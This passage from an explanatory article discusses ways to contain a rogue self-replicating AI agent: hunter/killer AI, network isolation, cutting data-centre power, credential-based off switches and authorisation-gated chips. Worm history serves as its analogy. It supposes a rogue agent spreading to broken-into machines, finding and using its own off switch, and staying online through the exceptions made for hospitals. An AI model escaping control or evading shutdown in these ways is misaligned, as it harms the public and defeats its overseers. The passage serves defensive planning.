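Welchia deleted Blaster, though according to Microsoft it sometimes failed to install the patch. It also sent out so much traffic in search of new machines that it slowed or blocked many of the networks it entered. In September, it got into the US State Department's computers and put the system for checking visa applicants out of action for several hours. Its author had apparently meant to help, and had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

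Welchia also arrived late, since Blaster infections had peaked on 13 August, two days after people first noticed Blaster. An agent that took weeks to spread would leave more time to prepare a response. But Blaster never changed or defended itself. When malware authors do respond to each other, the result can be more malware. Netsky, a worm from February 2004, removed the rival worms Bagle and Mydoom, and its author traded insults with theirs in the code. By June there were about 29 versions of Netsky and 28 of Bagle.

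A hunter/killer AI would have to beat an adaptive opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because an AI with tight restrictions could lose to one without any. Even an off switch is a risk, since the rogue agent might find it and use it, much as police used Emotet's own servers against the malware.

The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue agent might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But a hunter too large to run on an infected machine would have to work over the network, and an internet shutdown would cut it off from its targets. Vermeer therefore suggests using such tools first and shutting down the internet afterwards, to limit whatever the tools had missed. The opposite order would work only if the hunter could run on the infected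 machines themselves, many of which the rogue agent would already be using to capacity.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Welchia supports both points. It could delete its target faster than any human team could, but it also caused trouble that its author probably never intended. A government that released a far more capable program would be using one self-replicating agent against another, on machines in countries that hadn't agreed to it.

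### Isolating part of the network

Vermeer left out smaller measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres, because they don't have global reach. But he expects them to be an important part of any response, and thinks planning with other countries in advance could allow coordinated local action instead of a single drastic step.

Isolating an infected machine has most of the benefits of a shutdown with far less disruption. An isolated copy can't spread, so isolation contains it as well as removal would, and disconnecting a machine is usually much quicker than cleaning it. An internet provider can also cut off a customer without altering anything on the customer's device, which avoids some of the legal trouble the FBI faced with home routers. Everyone else stays online, so updates and investigators can still reach their machines. If the provider cuts off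 a customer by mistake, it can reconnect them the same day.

Isolation can also be selective. Iran used filtering for repression, but the same technique would let defenders block nearly all of a region's traffic while keeping hospitals connected and software updates available. The exceptions would be the weak point, because an agent that was already on a hospital's computers, or could get onto them, would stay connected too.

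Isolating the affected networks requires knowing at least roughly where the copies are. The less defenders know, the more they must disconnect, and the closer the disruption comes to that of a general shutdown. If they cut off a whole university because of one infected server, the agent can still spread among the university's other machines. Officials also might not know where to begin, as happened to participants in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues.

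Cutting the power to a data centre would stop every copy running there, whereas disconnecting it from the network would leave them running. It would also stop every other customer's work, and the backup power and legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe could delay the shutdown. The weights would still be on the disks, so somebody would have to clean the machines before restarting them.

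More precise off switches are becoming available. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can halt a single agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials it needs. This could be very useful to a company whose own agent misbehaves, but it can't stop a copy that has moved elsewhere and no longer needs those credentials.

In 2024, the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. This might let authorities switch off a rogue agent's hardware without cutting anyone's internet connection, even without knowing where the hardware was, provided they could tell which chips' authorisations to withhold. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank said they would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the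 technology in all advanced chips. Chips already sold without it would keep working.
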